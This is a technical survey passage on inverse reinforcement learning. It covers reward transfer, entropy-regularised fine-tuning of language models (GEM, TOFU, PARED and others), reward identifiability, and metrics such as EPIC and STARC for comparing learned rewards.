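*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make the best use of limited demonstrations when a learner has expert data from one environment and already knows where it will use the reward. If the learner estimates the reward first and then plans with it, errors in the estimate pass directly into the plan. Solving both problems together cancels the main effect of one such error, the failure of the estimated values to satisfy the first environment's Bellman equation. Other sampling errors remain, and the guarantees hold only if the expert data cover the situations the new policy will meet. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

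The method deals with sampling error but not with ambiguity. Hao and colleagues first choose one of the rewards that explain the expert's behavior equally well, for example by fixing the average reward of the actions in each state. If the true reward doesn't satisfy this rule, the answer can be wrong even with unlimited data. If each state's average cost were set to zero in the commute, the model would predict that 18% of drivers take the extended side road, when the true figure is 99%.

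In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. The learner first tries each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the least certain parts of the reward. Their bound on the policy's shortfall in a new environment has two terms. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments would not reduce it.

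They tested this on small random environments with 20 states, giving each method 100 demonstrated trajectories. The table shows the largest shortfall over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In one, the ten available environments differed from each other by similar amounts, and in the other the differences were uneven.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
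|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, entropy-regularised IRL transferred worse than a cloned policy, so learning a reward brought no benefit. The first three methods used the same entropy-regularised objective and the same flexible reward, with a separate weight for each state and action. They differed only in the choice of environments, and choosing environments with evenly spread differences cut the shortfall by more than 80%. In these tests, the learned reward therefore transferred poorly because a single environment doesn't provide enough information to determine such a flexible reward.

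The experts in these experiments were simulated and exactly soft-optimal, and the learner knew their temperature. In a second test, on 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as with 100 taken from each maze in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert moves at random there, so the learner can infer that all the reachable squares are equally good. Villin and colleagues show that an expert who departs from the model adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. If a person gave up and stood still in a blocked maze, the same learner would infer a reward for waiting.

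## Does the same trade-off arise when language models learn from demonstrations?

The same trade-off between fitting the sample and smoothing it away arises when language models learn from demonstrations. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pretraining). Most then train it further on a much smaller collection of prompts and well-written answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model can overfit those answers, and researchers have tried both entropy terms and learned rewards as remedies. The usual smoothing, however, pulls the policy toward the pretrained model instead of toward equal probabilities.

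### Writing as a sequence of decisions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, including the prompt. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the policy is the language model itself. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the transitions are deterministic and known, and the reward is the only part of the decision process that is missing.

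Supervised fine-tuning is then behavioural cloning with log loss, usually called cross-entropy in this field. Sun and van der Schaar and the more recent overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) both give the quadratic growth of cloning's errors as a reason to prefer IRL. But Foster, Block and Misra showed that such growth is not inherent to cloning with log loss, which weakens that reason.

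When transitions are deterministic, the 2008 and causal versions of maximum entropy agree, and neither makes the systematic error of overvaluing gambles. But the sum over trajectories is no easier to compute. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000²⁰⁴⁸ possible texts of 2,048 tokens.

Text also never returns to an earlier state. Beyond the first few words of an answer, almost every state in the data occurs only once, so the token that follows it has a recorded frequency of 100%. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would reproduce the demonstrations word for word.

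### The starting model as the reference

A policy that chose tokens with equal probability would write gibberish, so the most random policy is a poor default for language. The pretrained model is a much better one. Most methods therefore replace the entropy term with a penalty on the policy's divergence from a starting model π₀. For a prompt x and an answer y, they

maximise E_π[r(x,y)] − λ D(π‖π₀)

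The solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ)

Expanding the divergence shows how this relates to maximum entropy:

−λ D(π‖π₀) = λ H(π) + λ E_π[log π₀(y|x)]

The objective still contains the entropy term, plus a bonus for answers that already have high probability under the starting model, π₀. If π₀ gives every answer the same probability, the bonus is constant and the objective reduces to the ordinary maximum-entropy one. As λ grows, the policy approaches π₀, whereas the policy in the car-park example approached an even split.

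*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with three possible answers, a starting model that gives each the same probability, and a single demonstration of the third. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the third answer a probability of 100%. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, the paper's version of IRL gives it exp(R/λ) / (2 + exp(R/λ)), which is 79% when R is twice λ. The other two answers get about 11% each.

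This result depends on the limit on the reward. When R is ten times λ, the third answer gets 99.99%. With no limit, the policy copies the sample exactly for any positive λ, as it did with an unrestricted cost.

If the starting model instead prefers the first answer, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and R is again twice λ, the policy becomes 53%, 19% and 28%. The demonstrated answer rises from 5% to 28%, while the other two keep their ratio of 2.8 to 1. Keeping that ratio helps if it was well founded. If it wasn't, the error remains, and with a fixed limit on the reward, no number of further demonstrations will remove it.

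### Adding entropy without adding nonsense

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, wanted to keep fine-tuned models from memorising their data and losing variety. They argue against the simple remedy of adding an entropy bonus to cross-entropy. The bonus for raising a token's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, which is why Shannon entropy favoured the unused car park. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, almost all are wrong at any given point. If each wrong token had a probability of one in a million, the model would pick one of them about 13% of the time. When they tried the bonus, the model inserted fragments of foreign words and computer code into otherwise normal sentences.

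Their own method, GEM, changes how much each alternative token's score falls. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the recorded token is the third. A cross-entropy step lowers the scores of the other three in proportion to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. GEM instead uses a sharpened copy of the distribution, obtained by raising each probability to the power 1/β and rescaling. With β = 0.7, the proportions become 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06, so the most likely alternative's score falls more and the least likely one's falls less. GEM's steps also shrink sooner as the recorded token becomes more likely. If the recorded token has reached 90% and there is one alternative at 10%, the alternative's score falls in proportion to 0.04 with GEM and 0.10 with cross-entropy.

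Li, Chen and colleagues prove that if the true distribution p gives every token some probability, GEM's solution f is proportional to p^β. This f minimises

D(f‖p) − γH(f), with γ = 1/β − 1

A smaller β therefore means a stronger entropy term. At β = 0.7, an 80/20 split becomes 73/27. But zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so where the data contain only one continuation, a model that fit them completely would still be certain of it.

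Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) proved in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that GEM's gradient is the same as that of cross-entropy applied to the sharpened copy. If training ran to completion, GEM would give the same result as ordinary fine-tuning followed by sampling at a higher temperature (1/0.7, or about 1.43). They point out that fine-tuning stops well before then, so the two can differ in practice. GEM's protection against memorising single continuations therefore depends on incomplete training.

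In the main experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes over about 61,000 answers. Both methods used the same data, starting model and settings, and nearly the same amount of computation.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, win rate with one answer | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat, win rate with the best of 32 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| Code, success with one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
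| Code, at least one success in 100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average loss on six general benchmarks | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

The average entropy of the next-token distribution was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. Single answers were about equally good, so GEM's benefit came from having more varied answers to choose from and from forgetting less. GEM learned no reward and generated no text during training, so only the change in the loss can explain the benefit. However, both models answered at a temperature of 0.6. If GEM acts mainly as a temperature change, sampling the cross-entropy model at about 0.86 might have produced much of the same benefit.

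### A wider test of diversity

Klypa and Cherednichenko compared fine-tuning objectives on nine models. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy made answers to short instructions more similar in all six general-purpose models. For example, the overlap between Mistral-12B's answers to the same prompt rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. With GEM, another of the objectives, the overlap was 27.7, and the quality rating was almost unchanged, at 4.1 out of 5 instead of 4.2.

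The results in mathematics were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GEM lowered the share of problems that models solved at least once in repeated attempts. The drop was 4 to 6 percentage points compared with cross-entropy, and it occurred in all three mathematical models. On the harder Minerva problems, GEM raised that share by 1 to 4 points. Li, Chen and colleagues had found a gain on GSM8K, from 88.8% to 91.1%, but they had trained their model on general chat data.

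Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of diversity partly to forgetting and partly to neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. Their objective, TOFU, combines GEM with extra weight on tokens that the model still predicts poorly. It solved the most problems at least once in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Part of the added variety thus came from fitting unusual demonstrations more closely. This variety came with a lower average success rate than cross-entropy in eight of the nine combinations, including a drop from 60.1% to 46.8% in one.

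### A penalty on the implied reward

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether IRL could improve fine-tuning without generating any new text. They started from inverse soft Q-learning, a method that trains a policy and its values and leaves the reward implicit. They showed that for one choice of divergence its objective is cross-entropy plus a penalty:

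−log π(a|s) + λ [V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′)]²

V is the soft value of the text so far, stated in rewards and divided by λ. The first two terms in the bracket add up to the model's logit for the recorded token, which is its raw score before the softmax. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the reward that the policy implies for that token. The penalty is therefore a cost regulariser, and it also links each choice to what follows. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. The objective does not penalise divergence from the pretrained model, which serves only as the starting point for training.

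They compared the methods using the same data and starting models, including T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Each training step took 4% to 44% longer than with cross-entropy. Accuracy gains were mostly small, and diversity gains were larger. On English-to-German translation with a PaLM 2 model, ordinary fine-tuning overfitted even with 285 million examples. The λ that did best on separate development data raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

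Their small-sample experiment is the most relevant to the entropy question. They trained T5 on subsets of XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. On the smallest subsets, ordinary fine-tuning got worse as training continued, while the IRL method did not. Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary fine-tuning did not give the same protection and made the summaries worse. The penalty on the implied reward, rather than entropy alone, prevented the overfitting. However, the comparison does not fully isolate causal entropy, because the bonus measured randomness only after recorded text, not after text the policy would produce itself.

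Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried mixing the model's own text into training. This improved diversity considerably but accuracy very little. They suspected that accuracy gains little because the model can't delete a wrong token, and tested this in a small simulated walk where 10% of moves went wrong. Training on the agent's own walks raised the success rate by more than 11% if the agent could step back onto the path, but made little difference if it couldn't. The analogy is imperfect because a language model can write a correction after a mistake, as recent reasoning models do.

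The model's own text mattered more for the reward. When it made up 10% of the training data, the rank correlation between learned rewards and a standard measure of quality was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics. The rewards implied by ordinary fine-tuning were almost uncorrelated with quality.

Adversarial imitation was much harder to use. In most control tasks the environment determines when an episode ends, but a language model can end its answer at any point. It can therefore learn to stop immediately if the classifier's rewards are negative, or to write until the length limit if they are positive. Wulfmeier and colleagues had to start from a model already fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and on summaries they also had to keep cross-entropy in the objective.

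### Learning from the model's own answers

Li, Li and colleagues build on the penalised objective with the starting model π₀. Their cheaper algorithm learns no separate reward model, since the policy itself implies a reward of λ log(π/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt. It works in rounds:

1. Generate an answer ỹ to each prompt with the current model.
2. Compute the margin m = log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − log[π(ỹ|x)/π₀(ỹ|x)], where y is the recorded answer.
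3. Adjust the model to reduce log(1 + exp(−m)), which favours the recorded answer over the generated one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a while, then generate new answers.

The theory behind the algorithm uses the gradient of m itself, with answers drawn from the current model. The part of the gradient that comes from generated answers then averages to zero, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 whatever the model's parameters. This leaves only the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning. Any advantage must therefore come from the practical changes, which are the curved loss in step 3 and the reuse of answers from a slightly older model.

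The experiments fit this reading. Li, Li and colleagues applied the algorithm to Zephyr-7B, an already fine-tuned model, using 50,000 prompts and answers. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 59.48 to 61.03. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), an earlier method that also trains a model to favour recorded answers over its own, reached 61.02 with the same data and starting model. The two methods, which both learn from the model's own answers, thus produced nearly the same gain. Li, Li and colleagues did not run further ordinary fine-tuning on this model, citing earlier evidence that it would do harm. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average of 37.27, and the best of several settings of the new algorithm gave 37.69. The new algorithm and SPIN also need computing time to generate answers, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't.

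A second algorithm does learn an explicit reward model. It produced better answers than ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 demonstrations, but took roughly as much computation as two fine-tuning runs plus generation. The same outside reward model that had selected the demonstrations also scored the answers. Because this algorithm also contrasts recorded answers with generated ones, the experiment can't separate the benefit of an explicit reward from that of using the model's own samples.

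### A reward with few features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward much more tightly. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of several topics, and length. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to learn to tell demonstrations from the model's answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to score higher on the classifier, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

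They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B with demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. The table shows how often another language model chose the trained model's answers over the original model's, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

When the demonstrations were cut to 500, ordinary fine-tuning lost 21 points, while PARED on its own lost only 7.5. This is what one would expect if a restricted reward overfits less but captures less of what a large sample contains. The two methods used the same demonstrations and original model, but not the same amount of computation, because PARED generates new answers throughout training.

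PARED also uses outside information, since the ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness come from a much larger model. Maximising the average of those two ratings, without learning anything from the demonstrations, reached 72.4%, practically the same as PARED alone. After fine-tuning, PARED did better, reaching 85.8% compared with 73.8% for maximising the ratings. On a second model, Gemma 3-4B, maximising the ratings did better, with 75.9% compared with PARED's 61.8%. Learning a reward from demonstrations therefore isn't reliably better than using a good rating directly.

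In another test, Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating the classifier after its first fit. The fixed classifier tended to score longer answers higher. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lengthened the average answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens, despite a penalty on divergence from the starting model, and the win rate ended at 58.1%. Updating the classifier during training kept answers near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for the fixed classifier and 84.6% for the updated one. Removing length also raised the win rate of PARED without prior fine-tuning from 72.1% to 84.6%, above the 79.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

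## How is a learned cost evaluated?

Researchers have judged the methods described so far by route predictions, robot scores, success in new environments and ratings of written answers. Most of these tests measure a policy, and only some reveal anything about the cost behind it. To interpret the results, we need to know what even unlimited demonstrations could determine about the cost. Most work on this question uses rewards instead of costs.

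### Rewards that lead to the same policy

Suppose an analyst knows a soft-optimal expert's policy exactly, along with λ, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the rewards that produce this policy are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = f(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) f(s′)

where f can be any function of the state. Whichever f the analyst picks is the soft value function of the resulting reward, so the policy alone gives no information about these values. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n numbers remain free.

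Take a process with two states in which the expert chooses the next state directly. Wherever the expert is, the next choice is state 2 with probability 80%. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Setting f to zero gives the logarithm of the policy as a reward. Setting f to 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2 gives a very different one:

| Move | Expert's probability | Log of the policy | Change from f = (0, 10) | New reward |
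|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 20% | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 1 → 2 | 80% | −0.22 | −9 | −9.22 |
| 2 → 1 | 20% | −1.61 | +10 | 8.39 |
| 2 → 2 | 80% | −0.22 | +1 | 0.78 |

The new reward leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, although a reader might conclude from it that the expert wants to stay out of state 2. Moving from state 1 to state 2 earns 9 less, but being in state 2 is worth 10 more one step later, which the discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 9.

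A second expert with the same reward can distinguish the two explanations. With a discount factor of 0.5, this expert would still choose state 2 on 80% of moves under the log-policy reward, but on only 7% under the new reward. Cao and colleagues proved that observing two experts determines the reward up to a constant if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a suitable way. Rolland and colleagues later turned this condition into their rank test.

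Comparing two experts can also show that the model is wrong. In the two-state example, every reward that fits the first expert predicts that the second will choose state 2 equally often from both states. If the second expert chooses it 80% of the time from state 1 but 30% of the time from state 2, no single reward fits both experts, so at least one assumption about them must be false. A single expert's policy can never show this, because the formula gives a reward that fits any policy in which every action has nonzero probability.

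Cao and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can matter a lot if the two environments are nearly alike. If the second expert's discount factor were 0.89, the two rewards would predict 80% and 78.3%. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 2,300 recorded choices.

A deadline can make the second expert unnecessary. On the last move of a task with a fixed end and no final bonus, no later rewards remain, so the expert's choice depends only on the immediate rewards. From state 1, the expert would move to state 2 on 80% of last moves under the log-policy reward, but on 0.05% under the new reward. Cao and colleagues proved that one expert can be enough in such tasks if the reward doesn't change over time, the analyst knows any final bonus, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. The recordings must show how the expert's choices change as the deadline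 approaches, so a single long recording of steady behaviour isn't enough.

### Likelihood and feature averages

The most direct test of a fitted policy is the average log-likelihood of N choices that the learner has not seen:

(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

A learned cost has to be evaluated on held-out data. On the commuter's ten recorded trips, a policy that copies the 70/30/0 split scores −0.61 per trip and the mileage-only policy of 70/15/15 scores −0.82, so the copy looks better on the training data even though it is overfitted. On new trips from the true policy of 60/20/20, the mileage-only policy averages −0.97, while the copy's score falls to minus infinity at the first tunnel trip because it gives that route zero probability. Ten held-out trips include a tunnel trip 89% of the time. In the other 11% of cases, the copy would probably still score higher.

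A log-likelihood means little on its own, since the best achievable score depends on how random the expert is. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* decomposes the expected loss into the divergence from the expert's policy plus the expert's entropy. The commuter's entropy is 0.95, so a score of −0.97 is almost perfect, but the same score would be poor for an expert who always took the highway. Analysts rarely know the expert's entropy, so log-likelihood works best for comparing models on the same trips.

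The main limitation of held-out likelihood as a test of costs is that it can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy. This follows from the formula for compatible rewards. The two rewards in the two-state example give every recorded choice the same probability, so no held-out set, however large, can show which one to use after the environment changes.

The feature difference compares averages instead of individual choices:

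‖E_π[f] − f̄‖

Here f is the vector of features and f̄ is its average over the demonstrations. An unregularised maximum-entropy fit makes this difference zero on the training data by design, so the difference there shows whether the optimiser has finished, not whether the fit is good. The 70/30/0 and 70/15/15 policies both average 5.3 miles. On new trips, which average 5.4 miles, both are off by 0.1, even though the 70/30/0 policy gives the tunnel zero probability.

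With a penalty on the weights, some feature difference should remain. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits a linear reward to the behaviour of payment fraudsters by reducing

θ · (μ_π − μ_E) + (λ_w/2) ‖θ‖²

where μ_π and μ_E are the average features of generated and real payment sequences, and λ_w is the strength of the penalty, which is separate from the entropy weight. At the minimum, the remaining difference between the averages is λ_w times the weights. To compare like with like, the learner gives the policy the first few payments of a real sequence and lets it generate the rest.

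The study then found that the generated sequences improved a fraud detector, both on stored data and in the live system of the payment company Ant International. This is good evidence that the sequences are useful. Analysts also use the reward weights to interpret fraud patterns, but the improvement is weaker evidence that the weights describe what fraudsters want, because a different reward could have produced equally useful sequences.

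### How well did the taxi model predict routes?

Route agreement measures how much of the distance actually driven lies on the route that the model considers most likely:

shared distance / distance driven

Ziebart and colleagues averaged this share over their 7,403 test trips and also counted the trips on which it was at least 90%. For the two models that assign probabilities to whole routes, they also reported the average log-probability.

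| Model | Distance shared | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-by-action softmax, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action softmax, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Compared with always predicting the fastest route, maximum entropy predicted about 730 more trips almost correctly. The log-probabilities differ more than the routes do. A gap of 1.06 means that, on a typical trip, the maximum-entropy model gave the driver's route almost three times the probability that the action-by-action model did. It is unclear which trips this comparison used, because the paper's text refers to the training set and the caption of its results refers to withheld routes. If the text is right, the log-probabilities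 can't rule out overfitting, but the risk was small anyway with only 22 features and more than 1,800 training trips.

The two rows for the action-by-action softmax use the same fitted weights. The lowest-cost route predicted drivers' routes slightly better than the model's most likely route did, so some of this model's error came from how it turned costs into probabilities. Someone who tested only the final policy would attribute that error to the learned cost.

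Route agreement doesn't measure how confident a model is. A model that assigns the commuter's highway a probability of 70% gets the same score as one that assigns it 99%, because both predict the highway. The taxi test also covered only familiar conditions. Ziebart and colleagues split the data by trip, so the same 25 drivers probably appear in both the training and test sets, and all the trips took place in one city over the same 12 weeks.

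They also converted the learned costs into seconds, so that a person who knows the city can judge whether they are plausible without any test data. Demonstrations don't fix the scale of a cost, so they set it by assuming that interstate driving takes place at 65 miles per hour. For example, the model adds 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which penalises routes made up of many short roads. Google Maps has since applied route learning on a far larger scale, and Rawat and Rust report that it improved global route quality by 16% to 24%. That figure measures the quality of recommended routes, which can be good even if the learned preferences are not unique.

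### Regret under a known reward

In simulations the researcher has written the true reward r, so it is possible to score a policy with it directly. The return is the expected discounted total:

J(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Most imitation studies report the learned policy's return, often rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The return measures only the policy. A cloned policy can get an excellent return without any cost function, and adversarial training can produce a policy with an excellent return alongside a useless reward.

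The expected value difference, also called regret, tests the learned reward r̂ by asking how much an agent loses by optimising it instead of r:

J(optimal policy for r) − J(optimal policy for r̂)

Regret is zero if r̂ is twice r or differs from it only by potential shaping, because neither difference changes which policy is best. But regret also depends on the environment in which the agent acts. Under the misleading cost that an unrestricted learner could fit to the commute, the highway is still the best route on the original map, so the regret there is zero. Once the side road leads straight to work, the same cost has a regret of 3 × 1.54 = 4.62 per trip, because the agent still chooses the five-mile highway over the two-mile side road.

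Regret also requires the true reward, which is unknown for human experts such as taxi drivers or fraudsters. Studies with human experts therefore use likelihood, agreement or usefulness instead, but these measures can't detect a cost that predicts well for the wrong reasons.

### Training a new policy

A stricter test is to freeze the learned cost and train a new, randomly initialized policy on it. This can reveal that the cost only guides agents already close to the demonstrations, as it did in the BC-IRL experiments.

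One way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and check the agent's behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a correct reward can fail this test if the reinforcement learning algorithm can't optimise it, and that a wrong one can pass if it happens to lead to the right behaviour in the test environment. In the paper's example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

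Changing the starting positions or the transition probabilities before retraining can catch such errors. Blocking A would reveal the mistake immediately, but changing the length of the path to A might not. A successful test supports the learned reward only for changes similar to those the researcher tried. Training several policies for each change, to distinguish a bad reward from bad luck in training, also takes a lot of compute.

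The best test of a cost learned from human experts would be a real change in their circumstances, but such a change may never have happened. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted the effects of lower taxes. The tax had varied little in the past, so the researchers needed a model of preferences to make these predictions and had few past changes to check them against.

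### Comparing rewards without training a policy

When the true reward is known, a learned reward can be evaluated by measuring its distance from the true one, which requires no training. The distance should be zero when the two rewards differ only in scale or shaping. Such a distance is a pseudometric, meaning it can be zero for two things that aren't identical, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

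Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The analyst draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the reward for every move out of a state, it raises the average reward for leaving that state by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels changes to the reward for moves into a state, and the last term removes constants.

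EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, known as the coverage distribution. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

which runs from 0 for a perfect correlation to 1 for exact opposites. In the two-state example, comparing the log-policy reward with the reward for f = (0, 10) directly, without the standard form, gives a correlation of −0.61 and a distance of 0.90. With the standard form, both rewards become −0.69 for moves to state 1 and 0.69 for moves to state 2, so their EPIC distance is zero.

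A small EPIC distance limits the regret. Gleave and colleagues proved that in a finite environment the regret under reward R is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where K measures how much more often the optimal policies make some transition than the coverage distribution does. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, including those of environments that nobody has tested, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur there. But it can be extremely loose. With 20 states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 1,600. If γ = 0.9, ‖R‖₂ = 1 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret can't exceed 20 in any case, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.00008.

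A large reward distance also does not prove that using the reward will lead to regret. If the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, every policy gets the same return, so regret is zero. Gleave and colleagues use this example to show that no reward distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment.

A more serious weakness of EPIC is that it ignores which transitions are possible. Suppose an agent in one of two states can stay or move to the other, and both actions always work. The true reward is 1 for ending up in state 2, and the learned reward is 1 for ending up in state 1. Both rewards also assign 10 to the impossible event of choosing to stay and ending up in the other state, and −10 to the impossible event of choosing to move and ending up in the same state. With uniform coverage of all eight combinations of state, action and next state, the EPIC distance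 between the two rewards is only 0.05. Yet a policy trained on the learned reward goes to state 1 and stays there, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

Leaving the impossible events out of the coverage distribution raises the distance to 1, and Gleave and colleagues advise doing so where possible. The standard form of EPIC still averages over them, even though a neural network's output for an event that can't happen is close to arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this averaging evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

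*STARC* (2023) proves that no EPIC-like distance is "sound", which roughly means that a small distance guarantees a small regret relative to the range of possible returns. Its own distances use the environment's transition probabilities to average each reward over the next states that an action can lead to. They then remove shaping, rescale the results to a common size and measure how far apart they are. In the example above, the impossible events disappear and the two rewards become exact opposites. Skalse and Abate used a distance of this kind to measure the effects of misspecification. The result applies to only one environment, so two rewards at a distance of zero on one map may lead to different routes on another.

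When the true reward is unknown, distances between learned rewards can still show whether different methods agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering the learned rewards and argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at similar results. This argument holds only if the methods make independent errors. Five maximum-entropy methods trained on the same demonstrations also share a model of the expert, so they may all make the same mistake.

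### Small average errors and large regret

The distribution of the test data also matters for simpler measures of reward error. Suppose the commuter's city has a ferry with a true cost of 20, compared with 7.70 for the highway, and a learned cost is correct for every route except the ferry, which it puts at 5. If the ferry accounts for one trip in a thousand in the test data, the average absolute error is just 0.015. Yet a planner that minimises the learned cost takes the ferry every time, at a true cost 12.30 higher than necessary. A soft-optimal policy with λ = 1 still takes it 91% of the time, so the added randomness helps very little.

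Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions allow high regret. Keeping the policy close to a reference policy, as is usual in language-model training, does not remove the problem in general.

Maximum-entropy training with an exact sum over trajectories would correct this mistake, but training on samples that contain no ferry trips might not. A test should therefore measure the reward's error on the trajectories a newly trained policy takes, as well as on the expert's.

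### How accurate is the estimated reward?

None of these measures indicates how much it would change with a different sample of demonstrations. Putting an error bar on a reward first requires deciding which of the compatible rewards to estimate. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues choose the reward with the lowest average squared value over the states and actions that the expert visits, and there is always exactly one such reward.

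In the two-state example, the smallest compatible reward is −1.16 for staying in state 1, −0.40 for moving to state 2, −0.48 for moving back and 0.29 for staying in state 2. It leads to the same 80% policy as the other compatible rewards. If the true reward were the one with f = (0, 10), the root-mean-square difference between the two would be about 5, and unlimited data wouldn't reduce it. The error bound limits only how far an estimate is from the chosen reward, which may not be the true one.

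Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound says that with high probability

squared error ≲ λ² × [ misfit + D × τ / N ]

The misfit is the smallest achievable divergence between the expert and the policies available to the learner, plus any penalty on the policy. More data doesn't reduce it unless the penalty weakens. D measures how flexible the set of policies is, so a larger D reduces the misfit but requires more data. N is the number of recorded steps, and τ is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the expert's position hardly depends on where it started. Consecutive steps are similar, so 10,000 steps with a mixing time of 50 contain about as much information as 200 independent ones. The bound also assumes that every policy in the set gives every action some minimum probability, which rules out a policy that never uses the tunnel.

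The factor λ² is partly a matter of units, since doubling λ doubles the rewards needed to explain the same policy. A second theorem holds the expert's soft values fixed and assumes that they vary smoothly across a continuous state space. For states with two dimensions and values whose slope is limited, its leading terms are

policy divergence ∝ (1/λ) √(τ/N)

squared reward error ∝ λ √(τ/N)

Doubling λ therefore halves the bound on the policy's error but doubles the bound on the reward's squared error. A more random expert has a flatter policy, which is easier to estimate, but differences in reward then produce only small differences in probability. This is another reason to evaluate the policy and the cost separately.

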